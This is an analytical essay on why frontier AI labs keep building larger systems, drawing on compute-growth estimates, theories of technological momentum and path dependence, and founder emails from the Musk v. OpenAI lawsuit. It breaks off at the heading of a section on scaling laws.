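# Why frontier AI labs keep building larger systems: organisational pressures toward scale

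## What are the labs building, and how did it get so large?

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, which Elon Musk founded as xAI and which now belongs to his rocket company, SpaceX. Their main product is the large language model, a program that learns to predict text and other data and can then answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks.

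Each generation of these models has needed far more computing power, or compute, than the last. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, shows that the compute used for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in total. Training costs have risen about 3.5-fold a year over the same period, and the largest computing sites can now draw as much power as a large city uses on average.

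Two different explanations fit that curve. The labs may have looked at the evidence before each generation and decided each time that a larger system was worth its price. Or they may have arranged their staff, contracts, buildings and habits of thought so that they build larger systems by default. Telling these apart requires care about what "larger" means, because its meaning has changed several times.

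### What can grow

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists three technical inputs to an AI system: data, algorithms and compute, with skilled people to combine them. Training sets the values of a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. In pretraining, the first and traditionally the largest stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of its training data, and the training program slightly adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. The compute needed for this stage rises roughly with the product of parameters and data, so doubling both requires about four times as much.

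A second kind of training, reinforcement learning, comes afterwards. The model attempts problems, an automatic check or another model scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. This also uses compute, partly because the model has to produce the attempts. Few figures on how much compute it uses are public.

Labs also use compute for inference, which means running the finished model for customers or for their own research. Inference compute grows with the number of users and the length of the work the model does for each of them. All of this computing happens on specialised chips in data centres, which are the last of the things that can grow and the only one visible in satellite images.

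Analysts measure compute in several units. They measure a single training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one step of arithmetic. They often measure a fleet of chips in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, that would provide the same computing power. They measure data centres by electrical power, in megawatts or gigawatts.

A lab can increase one of these quantities while holding another constant. It might keep the parameter count flat but train on more data and let the model work longer on each answer. The lab would then appear to have stopped scaling if judged by parameter count alone, even though its electricity use would keep rising as before.

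### From two graphics cards to a gigawatt

In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network they had trained on two video-game graphics cards. Sastry and colleagues credit the start of the deep learning era, around 2010–2012, to this use of graphics chips, which let networks grow much bigger. At that point a "larger" network meant one with more layers and parameters, and its size was limited by what a few cards could hold.

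The next big step owed little to scale. In 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Sastry and colleagues note that the researchers invented it with about as much data and compute as earlier work had used. The transformer turned data and compute into capability more efficiently, which made extra compute more worth buying. That same year, OpenAI's leaders concluded that they would need far more compute.

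For a few years after that, labs mainly described a model's size by its parameter count. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in 2019, and GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020, more than a hundred times as many. In 2020 OpenAI researchers also published scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data and training compute, and "larger" increasingly came to mean more total pretraining compute. Parameter count is now a much less useful measure of scale.

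Labs raised that total by running more chips in parallel, buying better chips, and training for longer. Epoch AI estimates that longer training runs account for about a third of the growth since 2018. Runs may stop getting longer, which could slow the trend after 2027 or push developers to use even more chips.

Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, labs bought compute mainly to do research and train models. Afterwards they also needed it to serve customers, and OpenAI alone now has about a billion. Chip purchases rose immediately in response. Nvidia's AI-related sales grew more than fourfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Quarterly additions to the world's AI computing capacity grew roughly sixfold that year and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

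The first sites on the scale of 100,000 advanced chips followed in 2024. xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee, reached the equivalent of 100,000 H100s that September, a little ahead of a Google site at 80,000. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has since doubled every seven months, with Amazon, Microsoft and Meta each holding the record for a time.

Also in September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. It had used reinforcement learning to train them to work through a long series of intermediate steps before answering. Building larger systems now also meant using more compute for this extra training and for generating longer answers. The top score on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen 14 points a year since these models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning.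 Progress was faster where labs had stopped relying on pretraining alone, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of compute because the new models also used new methods.

The size of individual training runs has become harder to track because Epoch AI has only limited data on closed models after early 2025. In September 2026 the largest run it knew of was still that of xAI's Grok 4, a 2025 model, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. This does not show that growth had stopped. The fivefold annual trend is well supported up to about early 2025, but the evidence for it is weaker after that.

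Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, first at about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026. Colossus 2 in Memphis follows at 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is third at 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. The data center figures are estimates, many of them inferred from cooling equipment visible from above, and Epoch AI expects about four in five to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Colossus 2 ranks first by computing capacity, with about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, fifteen times the record of two years earlier.

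A typical one-gigawatt site takes around two years to build, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that it costs about $38 billion before it opens. Colossus 2 had cost an estimated $35.8 billion by August 2026, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) projects that the total will reach $58 billion by early 2027.

Much of the new demand comes from agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, often with many copies working together. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI also estimates that the chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million frontier-model agents at once, a range that may be so wide because such measurements are new.

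### What the extra compute goes into

A gigawatt data centre can do more than train one gigantic model. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the biggest site of late 2025 could repeat the training of GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, over twenty times in a month. A lab can use that capacity for one much larger run, for many experiments, or to serve customers.

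Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) divides OpenAI's 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and inference. Research had a larger share in 2024, but most of that research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

Costs show the same pattern. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's database to chart the record cost of a training run over time. The record was below a million dollars a decade ago and is now in the hundreds of millions, about ten times the cost of GPT-4. Anthropic's total spending on compute rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, an increase of about ninetyfold at an annual rate. The two multiples are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic started small and labs don't disclose their recent training costs, but the gap between them is still large enough to matter. Spending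 seems to have grown fastest on everything around the final training run, so the wish for a bigger model would leave most of the spending unexplained.

| Quantity | History (before 2025) | Latest estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's data-centre power | 0.2 GW (end of 2023), 0.6 GW (end of 2024) | 1.9 GW (end of 2025) | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI's compute, in H100-equivalents | 103,000 (2023), 386,000 (2024) | 1.7 million (end of 2025) | Epoch AI |
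| Largest data centre, in H100-equivalents | 100,000 (September 2024) | 1.5 million (November 2026) | Epoch AI, Epoch AI |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | $433 million (2023) | close to $40 billion a year (third quarter of 2026) | Epoch AI |

### The labs' share of the world's AI compute

The frontier labs set off this build-out but do not account for most of it. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's research, training and inference together used 10–15% of the AI compute in operation worldwide at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used perhaps 20–30%. With the frontier divisions of Google and Meta included, the five probably used less than half.

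That "probably" depends on how quickly buyers get their chips running. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's later median estimates, from September 2026, put the five labs' total at about 6.1 million. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million were in operation and the labs had 38% of them. If it takes two, about 12 million were in operation and the labs had 51%. The shorter delay looks more likely, because the cloud company CoreWeave reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year. The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta are the least reliable, because neither parent company discloses exactly how much of its fleet goes to its frontier lab.

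The rest goes to smaller developers, models whose weights anyone can download, and other uses such as image generation, biology and the systems that choose what people see on Instagram. Google and Meta would own enormous numbers of AI chips even if they had no frontier lab. Total data-centre construction is therefore a poor measure of what the labs themselves have decided. The compute the labs use is a better measure. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from other companies, under contracts that now cover several gigawatts.

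Their share of the world's computing power is also rising. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. Epoch AI gives the example of two companies that hold 20% of the total and quadruple their computing power each year while the world's total triples. They would double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80% within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry makes chips. Spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI thinks that sustaining fourfold growth from there would be feasible only if AI had begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically. Growth may well slow within a few years whatever the labs want, so a slowdown would be weak evidence about their motives.

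### Momentum, or the same choice made again

The historian Thomas Hughes studied a similar problem in *Networks of Power* (1983), which follows the spread of electricity in America, Britain and Germany between 1880 and 1930. He used the term "technological momentum" for what he saw. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) explains that once a large technology is in wide use, engineers have specialised in it, factories exist to make its parts, and investors and banks have invested heavily in its physical plant. Professional societies, universities and government agencies grow up around it and, in Hughes's words, "also add to the momentum". Alternatives remain possible but become much harder to pursue.

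Hughes wrote about whole systems, but he also saw the effect inside single companies. In *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, Hughes (1991) describes the career of Elmer Sperry, who invented a gyrocompass for steel ships. Established manufacturers were seldom willing to give up product lines in which they had invested much skill, knowledge and capital, so Sperry often had to create a new company for a new device. *Momentum*, an undated essay in technology studies, offers one reason for their reluctance: an organisation's early technical choices shape its culture, which then keeps it from exploring alternatives.

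The Sperry story has a weakness as evidence, though, and the same weakness applies to the AI labs. An outsider can't tell whether a manufacturer refused a strange new compass because its history limited what it would consider, or because it compared the compass's prospects with a product that was selling well and made a sound decision.

Hughes also did not think that momentum was inevitable. In the early twentieth century, London had 65 electrical utilities and 49 different types of supply system, when Chicago had already merged its supply into one. The cause was the law rather than British engineering, because Parliament had protected the boundaries of local government and electrical networks had to follow them. American Heritage's *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, an interview with Hughes, reports his view that technology is "quite tamable".

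Economists have a related concept, path dependence. In *Path Dependence*, Puffert defines it as the dependence of economic outcomes on earlier outcomes, not only on current conditions. Choices that people make for temporary reasons can long outlast those reasons. For example, the standard railway gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches comes from lines built for horse-drawn coal carts near Newcastle. George Stephenson knew the gauge from those lines and kept it, and later railways copied it so their trains could run on their neighbours' track.

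The economist W. Brian Arthur showed how this can happen even when everyone behaves sensibly. In the model of Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, two technologies, A and B, compete for adopters who arrive one at a time in random order. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology improves as more people adopt it. Take the numbers that Puffert adapts from Arthur's later work. A person who prefers B gets a payoff of 10 from it, plus 0.1 for every earlier adopter of B. The same person gets 8 from A, plus 0.1 for every earlier adopter of A. That person will choose A when

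8 + 0.1*n*(A) > 10 + 0.1*n*(B), which means *n*(A) − *n*(B) > 20.

So once A is more than 20 adopters ahead, even the people who prefer B choose A, and the lead can only grow. Before that point, the lead rises and falls with the order of arrivals. Eventually either A or B gets far enough ahead that everyone chooses it, and nobody could have predicted which one from the preferences alone.

A second version of the model shows how the worse technology can win. Each adopter of A gets a return of 10, plus 0.1 for each earlier adoption of A, while each adopter of B gets 4, plus 0.3 for each earlier adoption of B. The first adopter chooses A, which raises A's return, so the second chooses A too. B would match A if each had 30 earlier adoptions, and with 90 it would return 31 to A's 19, but no individual ever has a reason to be the first to choose B. Arthur (1989) concluded in *Competing Technologies,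 Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that an economy can lock itself into a path that is "not necessarily efficient" and that ordinary taxes or subsidies will not easily change.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected in 1995 that some people in real markets look ahead. Anyone who owned technology B could sell it at a loss to the first few dozen buyers and recover the money later. Puffert summarises their view as being that a bad outcome is unlikely to last if people could profit from fixing it. He replies that foresight is usually poor in the cases that matter, because people don't know the payoffs of a new technique when they make the early choices.

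Both points apply to frontier labs, but they support opposite conclusions. Unlike the small, passive adopter in Arthur's model, a lab raises billions of dollars, employs people to estimate future payoffs, and can fund a rival method it believes in through unprofitable years. This makes purely accidental lock-in less plausible here than for railway gauges. But compute-hungry methods have had more than a decade of better chips, better software and trained staff, and nobody knows how well an alternative would perform after similar investment.

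Puffert also describes a simpler kind of persistence, which he calls trivial. Owners keep using old equipment because they have already paid for it, and they retire it when it wears out. This is a good explanation of why SpaceXAI keeps Colossus 2 running, but not of why anyone orders another system like it.

Organisational momentum is the tendency of an organisation to continue on a course after the reasons for choosing it have weakened. The alternative is a repeated choice, in which the organisation continues because the reasons still hold. Researchers need three kinds of evidence to tell which explains a lab's decision to build a larger system: what the original reasons were, whether they later weakened, and what the lab then did. Growth alone is not enough to distinguish the two, and neither is an end to internal debate, since people may have stopped arguing because they kept reaching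 the same answer.

A lab's reasons can also change. A lab that wanted chips for research in 2020 and for paying customers in 2024 had a new reason, and buying more was a new choice. But if the only new reason is that backing out would, for example, trigger a contract penalty or scare investors, the lab is continuing because of its earlier decision. That counts as momentum, even though continuing may be rational for the people in charge.

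The meaning of "larger" has shifted from parameters to total training compute, then to reinforcement learning and inference. This shift is hard to interpret because it could show that labs respond quickly to what works or that they answer every new problem with more compute.

Frontier AI labs might keep building larger systems because of scientific belief in scaling, computing contracts signed years ahead, investors' expectations, research routines, professional identity and competition between labs. Some of these pressures, such as competition, can give labs a good new reason to scale up each year, but a contract may bind a lab long after its reason for signing has gone.

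## What do internal records say about why labs chose scale?

Most frontier labs have never published the arguments that led them to build larger systems. OpenAI's are on record mainly because of a lawsuit. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 and sued it in 2024, alleging that it had betrayed its nonprofit mission. The case made public years of the founders' emails, texts and private notes.

OpenAI posted many of these documents itself. The longest set is in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, which OpenAI published in December 2024 to show that Musk had once favoured the change he was suing over. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, published in The Verge, lists the trial exhibits, including some that OpenAI's posts leave out.

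The founders gave four main reasons for their decisions: a belief that more compute would produce better AI, fear of Google, money, and control of the company. Money meant both the capital the lab needed and the wealth some founders hoped for.

### Fear of Google came first

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that there was almost certainly no way to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, someone other than Google should do it first. Google had bought the London AI lab DeepMind the year before. That November, Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding rather than $100 million, so that OpenAI would not look hopeless beside Google and Facebook. In its March post *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, OpenAI (2024) reported that the nonprofit had actually raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million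 from other donors.

At that stage the founders did not think compute was their main shortage. Ilya Sutskever, one of the three Toronto researchers behind the 2012 image-recognition result, had become OpenAI's leading scientist. In February 2016 he told Musk that nobody could yet build AI because the field lacked key ideas, which came from top people. Massive computing clusters were well worth having, he wrote, but "play a less important role".

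### The estimate of 2017

Sixteen months later Sutskever had changed his mind. On 12 June 2017 he sent Musk an update that distinguished two uses of compute: running one big experiment quickly, and running many experiments at once. Until recently, he explained, a large cluster had helped only with running many experiments, which was why a university lab could still compete with Google. Now engineers could join hundreds of chips together and run an experiment 100 times bigger than one machine could handle, in about the same time. He attributed 95% of progress to big, fast experiments, but did not say how he had arrived at that number.

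Sutskever's evidence came from Dota 2, a competitive video game that OpenAI was teaching an AI to play. Each experiment on a simplified one-against-one version already used more than 1,000 processor cores, and the full five-a-side game would need experiments at least ten times larger. He asked for ten times as many GPUs, or graphics chips, within one to two months. Musk replied the next day that they should find the cheapest way to make sure compute was not a constraint.

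Sutskever set out the whole argument in a longer email on 12 July. He wrote that neural networks were an old, simple idea that had needed only modern hardware to work. Breakthroughs, he argued, had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train, because researchers lose track of longer experiments and use a bigger model when training takes less time. The available hardware therefore limited which discoveries they could make. He expected deep learning hardware to become ten times faster every year for four or five years. In as little as four years, he thought, a single overnight run might have enough compute to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a very broad range of tasks. Finding the right algorithm would take another two to four years of experiments.

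Sutskever thought that the field needed new ideas as well as hardware. He listed several that it still lacked, such as how a system could use what it knows about one thing to learn another. He compared compute to a particle accelerator. Physicists still need theories, but they cannot test them if the machine is too small.

In the plan that followed, OpenAI would go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible, at a cost of up to $12 million for the hardware and $5–6 million in running costs over the next year. It would grow from 55 people to 200 by January 2020. Hardware spending would have to rise exponentially each year, but Sutskever had "reason to believe" that less than $10 billion of hardware would be enough to build AGI.

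In the same email, Sutskever compared OpenAI's hardware with its rivals'. He estimated that Google Brain, Google's own research lab, had around 100,000 GPUs and Facebook's lab had 15,000–20,000. DeepMind had rented 5,000 from Brain for AlphaGo, its program for the board game Go, which was as many as OpenAI was aiming to have in total. He also wanted OpenAI to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to chips from the startup Cerebras.

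Belief in scale and rivalry with Google are hard to separate as motives for this plan, but Sutskever's forecast helps. If chips were about to become ten times faster every year, as he predicted, a patient lab could wait and buy the same computing power later for much less. Belief in scale explains why OpenAI wanted a big cluster eventually, but not fully why it was in a hurry. The hurry makes more sense if OpenAI feared Google would get there first. OpenAI also needed impressive results every year to attract funding, which was another reason not to wait.

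Sutskever was writing to Musk, the lab's biggest donor, so the email was partly a pitch. But the $10 billion figure does not seem to have been invented to persuade him, because OpenAI president Greg Brockman still treated it as the eventual target in his private journal that November.

Sutskever's 2017 estimate now looks low. Rooprai (2026) reports Brockman's testimony that OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026 alone, five times what Sutskever had thought might cover all the hardware for AGI. The two figures cover different things, because the 2026 figure includes running a chatbot for a billion people, and Sutskever's estimate left out most of that use. Still, part of the original case for scale was the belief that a limited sum would be enough to reach AGI. OpenAI kept spending long after it passed that sum, and by then customer demand had given it a new reason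 to do so.

### A company, and who would control it

OpenAI says it had to become a company because AGI would take billions of dollars a year, more than donors would ever give. The documents support most of this, but Musk had doubted the nonprofit form before anyone made the 2017 estimate. In November 2015 he suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it, because he thought the planned pay arrangements gave staff muddled incentives. In December 2016, according to the exhibits Field lists, he told colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that the nonprofit might have been a mistake, that DeepMind was moving very fast and that OpenAI lacked urgency. Compute later became the strongest argument for forming a company, but Musk already had other reasons to want one.

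On 13 July 2017, the day after Sutskever's long email, Brockman met Musk to discuss a merger with Cerebras. When the talk turned to OpenAI's structure, Musk said that the nonprofit had been right early on but might no longer be, and Brockman and Sutskever agreed. A week later Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI and called it "another reason to change course". Brockman answered that OpenAI should become a for-profit company for AI research and hardware in 2018 and a government project at some unspecified later date. On 11 August OpenAI's system beat the world's best players at one-on-one Dota, and that night Musk called the win "the triggering event" for the next step.

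Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between for Musk and the other founders, wrote in her notes from that month that Brockman and Sutskever hoped to raise well over $100 million to start with, because they worried that the data centre alone would cost that much. But their one non-negotiable demand was that no single person could have absolute control of AGI if the company created it.

Musk wanted majority ownership, initial control of the board and to be chief executive. A draft share table gave him 51.2% and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever about 11% each. His quarterly donations of $5 million stopped in August, and in September he had a public benefit corporation registered. A public benefit corporation, which the founders usually called a "b-corp", is a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose.

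Brockman and Sutskever backed out on 20 September. They told Musk that his terms could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and reminded him that he feared a dictatorship under DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis. They also admitted that during the talks they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions, and so had not pushed back on control. This admission is some of the better evidence in the record, since it made them look worse and they had nothing obvious to gain from inventing it. Musk replied that discussions were over. Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

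In his journal from the same months, Brockman considered both his personal wealth and independence from Musk. In an entry that Fortune (2026) dates to September 2017, he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He added that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics".

OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) prints longer extracts from 6 November. Brockman ranked three options: a b-corp with a suitable control structure, a nonprofit with lots of funding, or leaving with Sutskever to do their own thing. He put OpenAI's needs for 2018 at no more than $150 million and wrote that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". Five months earlier, Sutskever had needed ten times as many GPUs within weeks. By November, then, the case for billions of dollars rested on Brockman's hypothesis that the world would look totally different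 once OpenAI had shown off a robot hand and won at five-a-side Dota.

Musk thought the larger sum was unrealistic. According to Brockman's notes, Musk complained that he had not expected to provide 70% of the cash and warned that donors who saw a figure of $10 billion would "run to the hills".

### "Billions per year"

Over the winter the founders considered raising $10 billion by selling a new digital token to the public, an "initial coin offering". Both sides dropped the idea by the end of January 2018. Musk then told the others that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". He saw only two ways forward: a major expansion of either OpenAI or the AI work at his car company, Tesla.

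Brockman replied with a three-year plan for OpenAI to build custom AI hardware, a massive data centre and the best software team, and to grow from 100 people at the end of 2018 to 900 at the end of 2020. He reported that rich people who believed in AGI had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. Even so, he wrote that OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit, because its moral high ground was its biggest tool. OpenAI's later timeline, in which everyone had agreed by summer 2017 that a for-profit was the next step, simplifies this history.

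The most developed case against an independent OpenAI came from Andrej Karpathy, a researcher whom Musk had hired away to Tesla. In a note, he argued that work at the cutting edge was "unfortunately expensive" and that OpenAI's funding could never reach Google's scale. If OpenAI kept publishing its research without being able to compete, he reasoned, Google would copy the results and apply them with far more compute. He thought turning OpenAI into a business might attract investors, but building a product would distract the researchers, and investors might push the company in the wrong directions. He preferred to attach OpenAI to Tesla and use revenue from car sales to pay for the compute. Musk agreed and forwarded the note. The others did not want to work at Tesla, and Musk left in February 2018.

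Musk's best-known contribution came ten months later, on 26 December 2018, when he wrote that without a dramatic change, OpenAI's chance of being relevant beside DeepMind and Google was 0%, "not 1%". He said several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

OpenAI has often quoted this email, which is good evidence of what Musk believed. But it cannot have caused the change of structure, because Altman had already sent Musk a term sheet for a for-profit partnership in August. OpenAI was also not about to run out of money. Nine days before Musk's email, Altman had told him that OpenAI should have enough for about two years "even with aggressive growth" and that he was working on a deal to move its computing from Google to Microsoft.

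OpenAI announced the new company, OpenAI LP, in March 2019. Investors' returns were capped, at 100 times their money for the first round, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board governed the company and, as Altman later explained to Musk, could cancel all the equity if safety required it. In the August term sheet, OpenAI had advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", since nobody knew what role money would play after AGI. Musk's money manager thought it looked like a plain for-profit. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019.

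Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reports that the 2019 change was meant to raise capital for computing and staff. Altman still described the need for money in terms of rivalry, texting Musk in October 2020 that OpenAI could not compete with DeepMind "without many billions of dollars" and that Microsoft seemed the least compromising way to get them. In 2025 OpenAI converted the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, in which the nonprofit holds a stake.

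From mid-2017, OpenAI's founders argued over whether to form a company under Musk, form one without him, remain a nonprofit with more funding, sell a token or merge with Tesla. They assumed far more compute in every case. Nobody in the published record worked out what a smaller lab might achieve or whether it would be worth having.

The lack of debate about whether to scale could mean that the founders had already settled the question. But it may also reflect how lawyers chose the exhibits. The lawsuit was about whether OpenAI had promised to stay a nonprofit, so a long argument about whether to scale would have helped neither side much and might never have become an exhibit.

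The emails do show a real change of mind between February 2016 and June 2017. The stated reasons were technical. Chips could work together on one experiment, and a game-playing system improved with more of them. By the test of original reasons, OpenAI's first large step towards scale was a choice, but judging the later steps requires separate evidence.

### What the trial added

The case reached a jury in Oakland, California, at the end of April 2026. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told jurors that Musk had cared about beating Google in the AI race, not about nonprofit status (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Altman testified that a for-profit structure had been the only way to raise enough money for safe and powerful AI (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026).

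Altman's "only" is stronger than the older documents support. If OpenAI joined Tesla, Musk had offered it a budget that would start at $1 billion a year and grow. The philanthropist Holden Karnofsky had disliked the move to a for-profit, and Zilis understood that he might give more if OpenAI stayed as it was. But no donor had come close to $10 billion, and donations to the nonprofit totalled roughly $135 million, little more than 1% of that. Altman's claim holds up if it means that OpenAI could not have stayed independent, remained a pure nonprofit and bought compute on Google's scale at the same time. The founders had chosen all three conditions themselves, and they gave up the pure nonprofit structure to keep the other two.

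Brockman spent much of his testimony explaining his journal. Local News Matters reports that he said a billion dollars would have made the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile. His stake in OpenAI is now worth nearly $30 billion, though he invested no money. Musk's lawyer asked whether he had given the other $29 billion back to the nonprofit, and Brockman conceded that he had not. In his defence, he said the nonprofit now held a stake worth as much as $200 billion and could do a lot of good with it.

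Brockman's journal shows that he thought about getting rich in 2017, but not that he would otherwise have chosen a smaller lab. Sutskever had made the case for compute before the ownership talks began, and Altman was willing to continue as a nonprofit. Personal gain better explains why some founders preferred one legal structure over another than why they chose scale.

Testimony given nine years after the event is also subject to ordinary lapses of memory. Brockman put OpenAI's computing costs in 2017 at about $30 million, but its tax return for that year lists total revenue of around $33 million, and Sutskever's July plan allowed at most $18 million for hardware and running costs over the following twelve months. Perhaps Brockman was counting discounted or donated computing at its full price. The overall trend is clear from the tens of billions he gave for 2026, but the older documents are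 better evidence of what the founders thought they were buying.

Musk and OpenAI both quoted the records selectively. Musk's lawyers cited a September 2017 call in which he wanted OpenAI to be an "essentially philanthropic endeavor". The fuller notes that OpenAI published show him asking how to "transition from non-profit" to a b-corp or an ordinary corporation that was still philanthropic in spirit. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* describes how, in January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers compared two documents that were difficult for OpenAI. In the first, from September 2017, Zilis told Musk that Brockman would like to continue with the nonprofit. In the second, from two months later, Brockman wrote privately that they could not say they were committed to it, because if they became a b-corp three months later, "then it was a lie". OpenAI replies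 that he was explaining to himself why they should *not* make Musk that promise, and that they never did.

On 18 May 2026, after about two hours, the jury unanimously decided that Musk had sued too late. His claims had a three-year time limit, and the jurors did not rule on their merits (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). They found that he had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021 (Ars Technica, *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees*, 2026). The jury's role was advisory, but the judge agreed and dismissed the claims, including one against Microsoft for helping. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

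No court has decided whether OpenAI broke a promise when it took investors' money for compute, or whether it needed the money. The trial's useful evidence about the founders' motives in 2017 is in the exhibits, not the verdict.

### Anthropic, Google and Meta

The only evidence available for the other labs is public statements and interviews. These are weaker than internal records because leaders use them to recruit staff, reassure investors or defend decisions they have already made.

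Anthropic is a useful comparison because its founders left OpenAI and then pursued scale too. Dario Amodei, who had been OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020 and founded the company in 2021 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues, some of whom had worked on GPT-3 and the scaling laws. Amodei has since said that the group believed models would keep improving with more compute, but that scaling alone would not make them safe. He has denied that they left over the Microsoft deal. He says that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive, and that people who trust each other should pursue their own.

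In a March 2023 essay, Anthropic gave its reasons for building frontier models. It argued that some dangers might appear only in very capable models and that some safety methods work only on large ones, so researchers studying these problems need access to the most advanced systems. Anthropic acknowledged that this work could speed up the AI race it was worried about.

The belief in scale is as strong in Anthropic's essay as in Sutskever's emails, but the argument for acting on it is different. Sutskever set a target and a price, while Anthropic's argument has neither because the frontier depends on what the leading labs have built. Each time a competitor trains a larger model, safety researchers have the same reason as before to want one too. An outsider would find it very hard to tell whether Anthropic's leaders had weighed the argument again or were simply following it as they scaled up.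 The essay also came out while the company was raising money and was days away from launching its first commercial model. This doesn't prove insincerity, but it does mean that Anthropic's principles and business interests both favoured scaling.

Google's decision in April 2023 was about how to use compute it already owned. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced that Google Brain and DeepMind would merge into one unit, Google DeepMind, under Hassabis. He said that one focused team backed by Google's computing resources would speed up progress. Its first project was a series of powerful models that could handle several kinds of data, which became Gemini. Jeff Dean, the unit's chief scientist, later recalled writing a one-page memo that argued against splitting people and compute among several language-model efforts.

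The OpenAI emails slightly support Dean's version. In July 2017, Sutskever passed on a rumour that Google Brain's neural network runs used up everyone's quotas at DeepMind. If two labs under one owner had been competing for the same chips for years, a merger was a sensible way to train a bigger model without buying anything. But that does not explain the date. Google had tolerated having two separate labs since 2014, and merged them five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Pichai did not present the merger as a response to a rival, but chief executives rarely do, and the timing makes competition the likelier trigger.

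Meta's leaders were more open about the gamble. In the summer of 2025, after a disappointing reception for its Llama 4 models, Mark Zuckerberg created Meta Superintelligence Labs and said that Meta would invest hundreds of billions of dollars in compute and that its business could pay for it. He also promised the new lab more compute per researcher than any competitor, so the compute was partly meant to attract researchers.

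That September, Zuckerberg said in an interview that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being too slow was the greater risk. In October he told investors that Meta should build early for the most optimistic forecasts. He said that if superintelligence took longer, the company could use the extra capacity in its existing business, and in the worst case it would slow new construction for a while as it grew into what it had already built.

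Of these accounts, Zuckerberg's comes closest to stating in advance what would make a lab slow down. He reasons that missing out would be worse than overbuilding, which he can believe without being confident in scaling. But the bet is hard to check from outside, because Meta can always use spare chips to choose which posts and advertisements to show. Its spending might therefore look much the same for years whether or not the forecast was right.

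## How strong is the scientific case for building larger?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all justified their spending by claiming, in some form, that more compute makes better AI. If researchers had good evidence for this when the labs first scaled up, and still do, organisational momentum explains less of why the labs keep building larger systems. The evidence has held up better than many critics expected in 2025. But it now supports using more compute in general more clearly than it supports ever larger pretraining runs, which were the original reason for buying the compute.

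### Sutton's lesson and the first scaling laws

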